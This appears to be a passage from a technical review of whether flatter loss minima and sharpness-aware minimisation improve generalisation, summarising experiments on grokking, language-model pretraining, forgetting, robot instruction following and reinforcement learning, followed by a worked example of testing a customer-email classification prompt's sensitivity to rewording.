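A bias is a constant that a unit adds to its input. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's output by its typical size across the examples, and layer normalisation rescales all the units' outputs for one example together. The answers in the middle column come from mathematical proofs (the proof for batch normalisation requires a special training set), and those in the last column come from experiments.

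*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (October 2026) uses a simple construction to show how a flat network with biases can memorise. Suppose there are 100 training examples and each input has 30 numbers, all either 1 or −1. The network has one unit per example. Each unit multiplies the input numbers by the corresponding numbers in its own example, adds up the results and subtracts 29. Its own example gives $30-29=1$. Any other input differs in at least one place, so the sum is at most 28 and the unit outputs zero. The network outputs the stored answer for each training example and zero for everything else.

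A network that has learned the rule needs only four units, one for each combination of the first two numbers. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is 32 for this network and also for the one that has only memorised 100 answers. The sums are equal because exactly one unit is active for each training example, and the output is equally sensitive to that unit's weights in both networks. Flatness therefore can't be used to tell the two networks apart.

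The size of the weights can distinguish the network with four units from the one that memorises. The squares of all the weights and biases add up to 16 in the first and 87,200 in the second. Wen and colleagues also relied on the size of the weights to prove that the flattest solutions generalise in networks without biases. They showed that a flat solution in such a network must have small weights, and that small weights limit how complicated a function the network can represent.

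With layer normalisation, SAM found a solution that generalises, even though equally flat solutions that don't generalise were available. Something other than flatness must have led SAM to that solution, and Wen and colleagues could not identify it. When SAM improves generalisation, this is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that flatness is the cause.

### Weight decay and delayed generalisation

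*Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* also tested SAM on grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get new ones right. The task was addition modulo 97 or 113. The paper trained transformers with one or two layers on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, with or without SAM and with or without weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

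In the next table, a run counts as generalising if its accuracy rose above 99% on both the training and held-out pairs. The last two columns show averages for one-layer networks trained on addition modulo 113, with $\rho=1.25$ for SAM alone and $\rho=1$ for SAM with weight decay.

| Training | Runs that generalised | Accuracy on new sums | Largest Hessian eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 0 of 20 | 31% | 0.002 |
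| SAM | 0 of 180 | 42% | 0.00001 |
| Weight decay | 19 of 20 | 100% | 0.055 |
| SAM and weight decay | 179 of 180 | 100% | 1.3 |

SAM alone produced by far the flattest networks, but none of them generalised, while nearly all the sharper networks trained with weight decay did. This is strong evidence that flattening a network isn't enough to make it learn the rule, at least on this task.

The sharpness comparison is less reliable, because confidence probably distorts it. Without weight decay, the weights can keep growing and make the network more confident, which would explain why even the networks trained with neither method looked flatter than those that had learned to add. This distortion doesn't affect the count of 0 in 180.

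Once weight decay was present, SAM did speed up generalisation. In one-layer networks adding modulo 97, it cut the average time until generalisation from about 11,200 passes through the data to 2,800. The construction with 100 units suggests that this happens because the memorising solution eventually becomes sharper as weight decay shrinks the weights, and SAM leaves a sharp solution sooner than ordinary training does.

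Each SAM update takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary update, so a fourfold reduction in passes is roughly a twofold reduction in computation. For the two-layer networks, the best speed-ups were 2.0 and 1.6, so SAM saved no computation. The one-layer networks that learned fastest with SAM also ended up sharper than those trained with weight decay alone, so it is hard to attribute their faster learning to the flatness of the final solution. The study found similar speed-ups on image and text tasks, but it could not separate the causes of generalisation there.

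### Whether flatness is necessary

At NeurIPS in 2025, Han, Adilova and colleagues argued that a network must reach a flat region before it can generalise. Their evidence also came from grokking, where pushing training towards sharper solutions delayed generalisation.

The SAM experiment shows that flat networks can fail to generalise, but *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* also contains sharp networks that succeed, so the two studies can't be reconciled by calling flatness necessary but not sufficient. Han and colleagues used relative flatness, on which a lower score means a flatter network. On addition modulo 113, the one-layer networks trained with SAM at $\rho=1$ and weight decay scored about 2,070 and got almost every new sum right, while the networks trained with neither method scored 48 and got 31% right.

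Relative flatness changes with confidence, so the two scores aren't comparable. But this also weakens the original evidence that flatness is necessary for generalisation, which used the same measure. Low raw curvature is certainly not necessary, because rescaling can make a network arbitrarily sharp without changing its answers. A defensible version of the claim would need a measure that doesn't change with scale or confidence.

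If pushing a network towards sharp solutions makes it generalise later, sharpness may hinder generalisation, but the delay doesn't show that sharpness prevents it. The two studies agree that flatness can affect how quickly a network generalises. There is good support for the claim that flatness is not sufficient for generalisation, but not for the claim that it is necessary.

### Why plain SAM did poorly in language models

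Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* that language models pretrained with SAM were slightly worse than those pretrained with AdamW, a standard optimiser that includes weight decay, even though SAM used twice as much computation per step.

Their explanation is that SAM flattened the model in an unhelpful way. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss is the product of how much the model's outputs respond to its weights and how much the loss responds to the outputs. SAM can reduce sharpness by shrinking either factor. Shrinking the first can make the function simpler, but shrinking the second can just make the model overconfident, which looks like flatness even if its answers are wrong.

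Singh and colleagues split SAM's effect into these two parts and tracked their sizes during training. In image models, the parts were similar in size for most of training. In language models, the part that acts through confidence accounted for nearly all of the effect. The two parts also tended to oppose each other, so reducing sharpness through confidence could make the function itself less well behaved.

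Their alternative, Functional-SAM, changes one thing. If $F$ stands for the model's outputs, SAM computes both factors at the uphill point, while Functional-SAM uses

$$\nabla F(\theta+\epsilon)\cdot\nabla_F L(\theta).$$

It therefore measures how the outputs respond to the weights at the uphill point, but how the loss responds to the outputs at the original point. Singh and colleagues combined this with preconditioning, which scales each weight's uphill step the way AdamW already scales its downhill steps. The table gives the loss on held-out web text. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text.

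| Weights | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Preconditioned Functional-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| 42.5 million | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.63 | Run failed | Run failed | 2.61 |

The advantage over AdamW shrank from 0.06 for the smallest model to 0.02 for the two largest. A 0.02 reduction in loss means the model gives the right next token about 2% more probability on average. Both methods took the same number of steps, but AdamW could have taken about twice as many with the computation the other method used.

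These models saw each batch of text only once, so they had little opportunity to memorise it. A lower loss on new text therefore mostly means that the model learned more from the same amount of text. It doesn't show that flatness narrowed the gap between the model's loss on training text and its loss on new text, which is the causal claim.

A single measure of sharpness can be misleading. For the smallest model in the table, the largest eigenvalue was lowest with SAM (2.7, compared with 10.6 for AdamW and 6.2 for preconditioned Functional-SAM), yet SAM also had the worst loss. Preconditioned Functional-SAM had the lowest sum of eigenvalues and the best loss.

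Acting on confidence can sometimes help. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied SAM to the output layer alone while training models to prefer some answers to others. The usual method pushes down the rejected answers, which can also make the preferred ones less likely. SAM reduced this side effect and improved results for three models with two to seven billion weights. Whether SAM's effect on confidence helps or harms seems to depend on what the training is for.

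### Protection against later changes to the weights

Flatness most clearly helps language models when developers change the weights after pretraining. They usually fine-tune the model on instructions or specialised data, and often quantise it (store each weight with fewer bits). Both changes can damage abilities the model already had.

Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that longer pretraining can make this damage worse. Beyond a certain point, more pretraining kept improving the base model but made the fine-tuned model worse. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Watts, Li and colleagues tested whether flatter base models avoid the problem.

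They start from a quadratic approximation. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$. After long pretraining the slope of the pretraining loss is small, so the loss rises by about

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\Delta^{\mathsf T}H\Delta}{\|\Delta\|^2},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian and $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of the change. This is the earlier formula $hw^2/2$ extended to many weights. Curvature in other directions doesn't matter, but nobody knows during pretraining which direction a later user will take. Watts and colleagues therefore used SAM to reduce curvature in general.

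They pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million weights using AdamW, with and without SAM, then fine-tuned them on five datasets at many learning rates so they could compare forgetting between models that had learned the new data equally well. The benefit of SAM was clearest in the model with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on StarCoder, a collection of program code. SAM reduced the rise in its pretraining loss by 80%, from about 0.5 to 0.1. The benefit was smallest on Tülu-3, a set of instructions, perhaps because that text is closer to the web text used in pretraining.

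SAM's base models were no better than AdamW's and sometimes worse. When Watts and colleagues compared models with the same pretraining loss, SAM's still forgot less. This suggests that SAM's advantage doesn't come simply from learning more slowly and stopping before the model becomes fragile. Liu and colleagues also compared models at equal loss, but they measured performance on a new task rather than forgetting.

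They also reduced forgetting without SAM, by using a higher learning rate in pretraining or shortening the final phase, in which the learning rate falls. The shortest final phase they tried, 5% of training, led to the least forgetting, while 20% gave the best base model. The high learning rates that seemed to do harm in the CLIP experiments were used during fine-tuning, when the model already had knowledge to damage.

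Watts and colleagues then tested whether curvature explained the results. SAM and higher pretraining learning rates both reduced curvature in the direction that fine-tuning took. The quadratic formula mostly overestimated the damage, and it became less accurate after longer pretraining or with larger fine-tuning steps, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. Still, few studies of flatness measure the proposed mechanism this directly.

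For a larger test, they used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion weights that had already been trained on four trillion tokens. They trained it on 50 billion more, once with SAM and once without, and the two versions averaged 42.9% and 43.2% on ten benchmarks. They then fine-tuned both versions and measured how far the benchmark average fell.

| Later change | Reduction in the loss of benchmark accuracy with SAM |
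|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath (mathematics) | 31% |
| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA (mathematics) | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3 (instructions) | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile (music) | None |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 40% |

(The main text says in one place that SAM helped on all four fine-tuning datasets, but the conclusion says that it didn't help on MusicPile.)

Most of SAM's advantage after quantisation comes from one benchmark, GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. Quantisation lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 44.0% to 21.6% without SAM and from 42.5% to 35.2% with it. On the other nine benchmarks, SAM reduced the loss from quantisation by about 17%, compared with 40% when GSM8K is included.

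These results show robustness to later changes in the weights, not success on new inputs. The benchmarks tested the same abilities before and after each change to the weights. A flat model could preserve a bad rule, such as returning the last number in every arithmetic problem, just as well as a good one.

The formula is also less accurate for the loss on a prompt than for the pretraining loss. The loss on a prompt usually has a nonzero gradient at the current weights, so fine-tuning could change that loss by much more than one would estimate from the curvature.

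### Robots that ignore new instructions

The most relevant test for prompts comes from robotics. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. When developers fine-tune it on a small set of demonstrations, it often learns to ignore the instruction. If every demonstration in a scene shows the robot picking up the cream cheese, the robot may do the same even when asked for the butter.

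This is a clear case of brittle generalisation. The pretrained model can recognise butter, and the robot may have handled butter in other scenes, but its training didn't pair this instruction with this scene. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhang and Bisk, 2026) tests whether SAM prevents the problem. Zhang and Bisk fine-tuned the model π0.5 on 40 simulated tasks, then tested it on new pairings of scene and instruction from three benchmarks, with 138 tasks in all.

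The table compares methods that used the same learning rate. The sharpness score is based on the largest rise in loss nearby, similar to that of Keskar and colleagues. Weight averaging combines the weights from several points in training.

| Fine-tuning method | Sharpness | LIBERO-PRO | LangGap | LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.022 | 35.6% | 33.2% | 48.5% |
| Weight decay | 0.021 | 37.7% | 34.4% | 48.7% |
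| Weight averaging | 0.015 | 34.6% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| SAM | 0.010 | 42.2% | 35.5% | 51.4% |
| SAM and weight averaging | 0.012 | 43.6% | 38.2% | 53.3% |

SAM raised the success rate by 6.6, 2.3 and 2.9 points. Zhang and Bisk emphasise larger improvements, such as 16 points on LIBERO-PRO, but they measure those against default fine-tuning, which uses a higher learning rate. More than half of the 16-point improvement came from lowering the learning rate, which doesn't require SAM.

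All the methods had an average success rate between 95% and 96% on the 40 training tasks. This makes the experiment close to a test of the equal-loss claim under distribution shift, and the result favours flatness. But flatter models didn't always do better. Weight averaging gave a flatter model than weight decay but did worse on two of the three benchmarks, and the best method overall gave a slightly sharper model than SAM alone. The table also has only one figure per method, so the smaller differences might disappear if the models were fine-tuned again.

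Applying SAM to only one part of the model worked less well. The part that produces movements was by far the sharpest, but flattening it alone gave about 37% on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 42.2% for flattening the whole model. The sharpest part of a model therefore isn't necessarily the one to flatten.

Zhang and Bisk repeated the comparison on a real robot with five household objects. Each scene had 50 demonstrations of a single task, and in the test the robot had to handle a different object. The success rate rose from 13.8% to 36.3% with SAM, which would correspond to 11 and 29 successes in 80 attempts. The difference is large but comes from only five test tasks, and even with SAM the robot failed almost two thirds of the time.

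A written instruction to a robot works much like a prompt, so this is the best evidence so far that flattening a model can help it follow new instructions. But the evidence concerns flattening during fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that someone with a fixed model could pick a better instruction by measuring sharpness.

### More ways to reach a right answer

*Flat-RLVR*, from October 2026, uses SAM in reinforcement learning, where a model generates several answers to a problem and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. With mathematics and code, a program can check the answers automatically. This kind of training usually makes a model's first answer better, but it also concentrates probability on a few familiar solutions. Some problems that the original model could solve in one of many attempts then become out of reach. (Researchers call this "distribution sharpening", which refers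 to the spread of the model's answers and not to the loss landscape.)

In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) added SAM to three versions of this training and tested two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion weights, on five sets of competition mathematics problems. SAM raised the average share of problems that a model solved at least once in 256 attempts by 1.2 to 3.4 points. The average share solved on a single attempt stayed the same or fell by up to 0.4 points.

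After ordinary training, the larger of these models could no longer solve 6.3% of all the problems. With SAM the figure was 2.8%. The share of newly solved problems was slightly higher with SAM, at 6.3% compared with 5.4%.

Kim and colleagues checked that their method had made the model flatter, which Shen and colleagues did not do in their soft-prompt experiment. Adding random noise to the weights raised the loss by 0.44 with ordinary training and by 0.06 with SAM. They also followed pairs of right answers, one common and one rare, and found that the rare answers kept more of their probability with SAM.

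Still, flatness may not have caused the improvement. The method also adjusts the uphill step to each problem's difficulty and subtracts the average from the gradients, and Kim and colleagues report that this subtraction helps the model explore. The differences are also small compared with the uncertainty. For the 1.5-billion-weight model with the most basic version of the training, the averages over three runs were 64.8% and 67.3%, with margins of 3.7 and 3.0 points.

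SAM added almost no training time, because generating answers takes much longer than computing gradients and Kim and colleagues used SAM only once every several steps. When they used it more often, the trained model solved even more problems within many attempts but even fewer at the first attempt. On a set of programming problems, SAM raised the share solved within 256 attempts from 85.6% to 89.6% but lowered the share solved at the first attempt from 56.7% to 54.5%.

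The test problems were new, but most were of the same kind as the training problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about distribution shift. The model also did not become more reliable on any single attempt, so a person who sends a prompt once and uses the first reply would gain nothing. The method helps people who can generate hundreds of answers and check them.

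## Checking one prompt in practice

A hypothetical online shop wants a language model to decide whether a customer's email asks for a refund. It has two prompts, and each gets 45 of 50 labelled emails right (90%). Prompt A is "Does this customer ask for a refund? Answer only YES or NO." Prompt B comes from an automatic optimiser and has six sentences, one of which tells the model to treat any complaint about a late parcel as a refund request. The shop will soon use the model on live chat messages and wants to know which prompt will still work there.

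### How much the tie shows

For a score $p$ on $n$ independent examples, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 90% accuracy on 50 emails, the standard error is 4.2 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 82% to 98%. Because both prompts ran on the same emails, the shop can also compare them email by email, which is usually more precise. If each prompt is right on three emails that the other gets wrong, their measured accuracies are equal, and the difference between them has a standard error of 4.9 points, compared with 6.0 if the prompts had run on separate emails. Either prompt could still be more than nine points better than the other.

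These intervals apply to other emails from the same source. *New Report*, from the US government's standards agency, NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. Chat messages may be in neither the fixed set nor the larger population.

### Fixing the behaviour and its scoring

NAAIMES, a network of government AI evaluators with ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU, published guidance for automated tests in July 2026. *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026) advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring before they start, and to check automatic scoring against human judgement. The shop has to decide, for example, whether "I'd like my money back or a replacement" counts as a refund request, and whether "Yes, she wants her money back" is a right answer when its software expects YES.

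The second decision can determine the result. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested several wordings of a prompt for the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. Accuracy with four of them ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before the model gave an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. The shop should therefore score the decision and the format separately.

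The 50 labelled emails should also include about as many refund requests as other emails. If 45 of them were not refund requests, a prompt that always produced NO would score 90% and look perfectly flat.

Vague prompts can exaggerate sensitivity too. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers. For LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings was 14.4 points with the minimal prompts and 0.6 with the fuller ones. On a news-sorting task, though, the fuller prompts often did worse. Even so, a prompt that doesn't name the permitted answers needs fixing before anyone measures its sharpness.

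### Choosing what to change, and by how much

The shop can add noise to a model's weights only if it can download them. This test is more relevant if the shop plans to quantise or fine-tune the model later. Rewording the prompt works through an ordinary interface and is more relevant if colleagues will edit the prompt. The shop in this example uses a commercial model, so it rewords the prompt.

The rewordings should change the text noticeably without changing the task. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for rewording questions that would also work for prompts. A language model writes the candidates, and a filter discards any that share 80% or more of their words with the original. A language model then checks whether each remaining candidate asks for exactly the same information, and another model checks that the candidate and the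 original imply each other. When people checked about 1,250 of the resulting pairs, they agreed that the meaning was the same for 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset.

Word overlap can't replace the checks on meaning. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, points out that "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" share no words, and that removing "not" from a sentence can reverse its meaning.

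The kind of change matters as well as its size. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions with various harmless changes. The most damaging change to words or letters, such as typing errors, lowered accuracy by 6.5% to 9.4% on average. The most damaging paraphrase by GPT-4o lowered it by 1.2% or less for seven of the models and by 5.7% for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's paraphrases may make questions easier by standardising the language. The shop should therefore have people write some of the rewordings.

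Prompt B's length complicates the comparison. Rewording one sentence changes half of Prompt A but only a sixth of Prompt B, so the shop rewords every sentence of both. It writes ten versions of each prompt and fixes the list before seeing any results. (With weight noise, the equivalent precautions are to use the same noise for both prompts and to try several strengths.)

### Matching loss and confidence

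If the shop can see the probabilities of YES and NO, it should compare the two prompts' losses as well as their accuracy. Confidence distorts sharpness measured from the loss, so the shop should rescale the model's raw scores until both prompts have the same average confidence. If one prompt still has a clearly lower loss, the equal-loss claim no longer applies, and the lower loss is itself a reason to prefer that prompt.

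A model's confidence may also be useful without any perturbation. Pecher and colleagues found that the scores a model assigned to the permitted answers correlated with accuracy across prompts, with a coefficient of up to 0.757. Measuring sharpness is worth the effort only if it adds information that these scores don't provide.

Many interfaces don't provide probabilities. In that case the shop can count how many answers change.

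### Measuring the two prompts

Running ten versions of two prompts on 50 emails takes 1,000 model calls. The shop also needs to run each original prompt several times, because answers can vary even when the wording is identical. NAAIMES notes that some variation remains even at temperature zero, which is meant to make a model always choose its most probable answer. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends repeated runs as a basic requirement, and Princeton's researchers used five per task. Running each original prompt five times on the 50 emails adds 500 calls.

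Suppose the shop gets these results:

| Hypothetical result | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original wording | 90% | 90% |
| Average accuracy, ten rewordings | 89% | 82% |
| Accuracy, worst rewording | 86% | 74% |
| Emails right in all eleven wordings | 84% | 70% |
| Answers changed by rewording | 2.6% | 12% |
| Answers changed by simply running again | 1% | 1% |

Prompt B looks sharper on every measure. The number of changed answers is worth reporting alongside the average. Across 13 models, Faghih and colleagues found that paraphrasing typically changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the most common result across the wordings differed from the result with the original wording.

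The worst rewording is the easiest result to misread, because chance alone can make its score look too low. Suppose all ten rewordings of a prompt have a true accuracy of 90%, and their chance errors are independent. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the worst rewording will appear about $1.54\times4.2=6.5$ points worse than it is. The gap is 3.6 points with three rewordings and 7.9 with 20. Messing uses the same formula for the opposite problem, where a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score.

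The bias is smaller when every rewording runs on the same emails, because an email that is hard under one wording is usually hard under the others. If the correlation between wordings is 0.75, the bias falls from 6.5 points to 3.3. In the shop's data, Prompt B's worst rewording is 8 points below the average of the ten. Even if all ten were equally good, the emails on which Prompt B's answers vary would put the worst one 5 or 6 points below the average, so there is little evidence that this rewording is especially harmful.

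The average is safer, but its error bars need to reflect that ten answers about one email are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this by resampling whole questions instead of single paraphrases. A simpler way is to calculate the drop for each email and treat the 50 drops as the data. For one set of results consistent with the table, Prompt B's average drop of 8 points has a 95% interval of about 2 to 14 points, and Prompt A's drop of 1 point has an interval of about −2 to 4.

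Prompt B's drop could also come from how the shop found the prompt. Suppose an optimiser tried 20 prompts, all with a true accuracy of 85%, and kept the one that did best on these 50 emails. If the prompts' errors were independent, the chosen prompt would score about 94% by luck. Its rewordings would share only some of that luck, so they would score closer to 85%, and the prompt would look sharp. Measuring sharpness on emails not used to choose the prompt avoids this.

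### Testing on another source

The shop now tests both original prompts on chat messages and, as a control, on fresh emails. Without the fresh emails, it couldn't tell a prompt that fails on chats from one that was never as good as 90%. NAAIMES recommends keeping the final test examples completely separate from those used for tuning, and calls failing to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

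The number of chats the shop needs depends on the size of the difference it wants to detect. Suppose Prompt A is right on 88% of chats and Prompt B on 80%, and that on 16% of chats, exactly one of them is right. The shop needs about 190 chats for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for this kind of calculation.

The chats should also come from many different situations. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a mathematics test that contains many variants of each problem template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. A standard approximation is that taking $V$ examples from each source multiplies the standard error by

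$$\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same source. Here $\rho$ was 0.74. If the shop's chats were equally alike, 100 chats about ten delivery problems would be worth only about 13 unrelated ones. Real sources can be much more varied. For programming tasks grouped by software project, Qiu found a typical $\rho$ of about 0.03, and at that level the 100 chats would be worth almost 80.

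### Four possible results

If Prompt B is sharp and fails on chats, the result matches what the sharpness hypothesis predicts. The rule about late parcels might be the cause, if customers who email about a late parcel usually want a refund but those who use the chat only want to know where it is. Deleting the rule and testing again would show whether it caused the failure. If Prompt B also does badly on fresh emails, the more likely explanation is that its original 90% was luck.

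If the prompt is sharp but still works on chat messages, it may contain an instruction whose exact wording matters. If "Answer only YES or NO" becomes "Answer briefly", the model may write a sentence that the shop's software can't read. Chat messages don't alter the instruction, so the prompt keeps working. This would show up in the separate format score, and the remedy is to stop people from editing the instruction. A rewording may also have changed the task, for instance from checking whether a customer is asking for a refund to checking whether they are unhappy with a purchase.

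**If the prompt is flat but fails on chats**, the model may be following a stable but wrong rule, as with the last-number prompt. For example, it may answer YES whenever the word "refund" appears, which could work for formal emails but fail for "give me my money back" and "I don't want a refund, just send a new one". The rewordings may also have been too mild, or the people who labelled the chats may have defined a refund request differently. This result is the most harmful for anyone who relied on the sharpness reading instead of testing on chats.

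If the prompt is flat and holds up on the chats, flatness may have helped, or the task may just be easy, or the chats may be much like the emails. The prompt would still need to be tested on a third source, such as transcripts of phone calls.

None of these results would show whether sharpness is a good warning in general, because two prompts are far too few. Suppose the true correlation between sharpness and held-out accuracy is 0.25 in size, about as strong as the better results for pFlat. Using Fisher's transformation, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level is

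$$\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{0.255}\right)^2+3\approx123.$$

This assumes that the shop knows each prompt's accuracy exactly. If true accuracies averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the shop measured each on 200 separate examples, sampling error would reduce the correlation to about 0.21, and the shop would need about 173 prompts.

### Sharpness or more test inputs

A sharpness reading needs few labels but gives the shop little information. With a correlation of 0.25, the flatter of two prompts would be more accurate about 58% of the time. If the prompts' true accuracies on chats vary as in the last example, testing each prompt on about five labelled chats would be equally informative. If they vary half as much, it would take about 21 chats. So if the shop can get 190 chats and label each in a minute, it should spend the three hours labelling them.

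Messing's results also favour testing more inputs. On MMLU, differences between questions within a subject accounted for 72% of the variance in the average score, so adding questions was the best use of a limited number of model calls. Once the questions ran out, averaging over several prompt wordings still reduced the error. A shop that has used all its labelled examples could do the same.

Measuring sharpness is a better use of effort than testing on new inputs if those inputs don't exist yet, such as before a chat service opens, or if only an expensive expert can label them. It is also useful when someone is certain to edit the prompt, because it measures the effect of the kind of change they will make.

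The two methods also work together. Counting changed answers doesn't require labels, so the shop could run the rewordings on thousands of unlabelled chats and label the ones where the answers disagree. Chen and colleagues found that a model's more sensitive predictions were more often wrong, so this should find mistakes faster than labelling chats at random. The shop would still need a random sample to estimate overall accuracy, because the selected chats would be harder than average.
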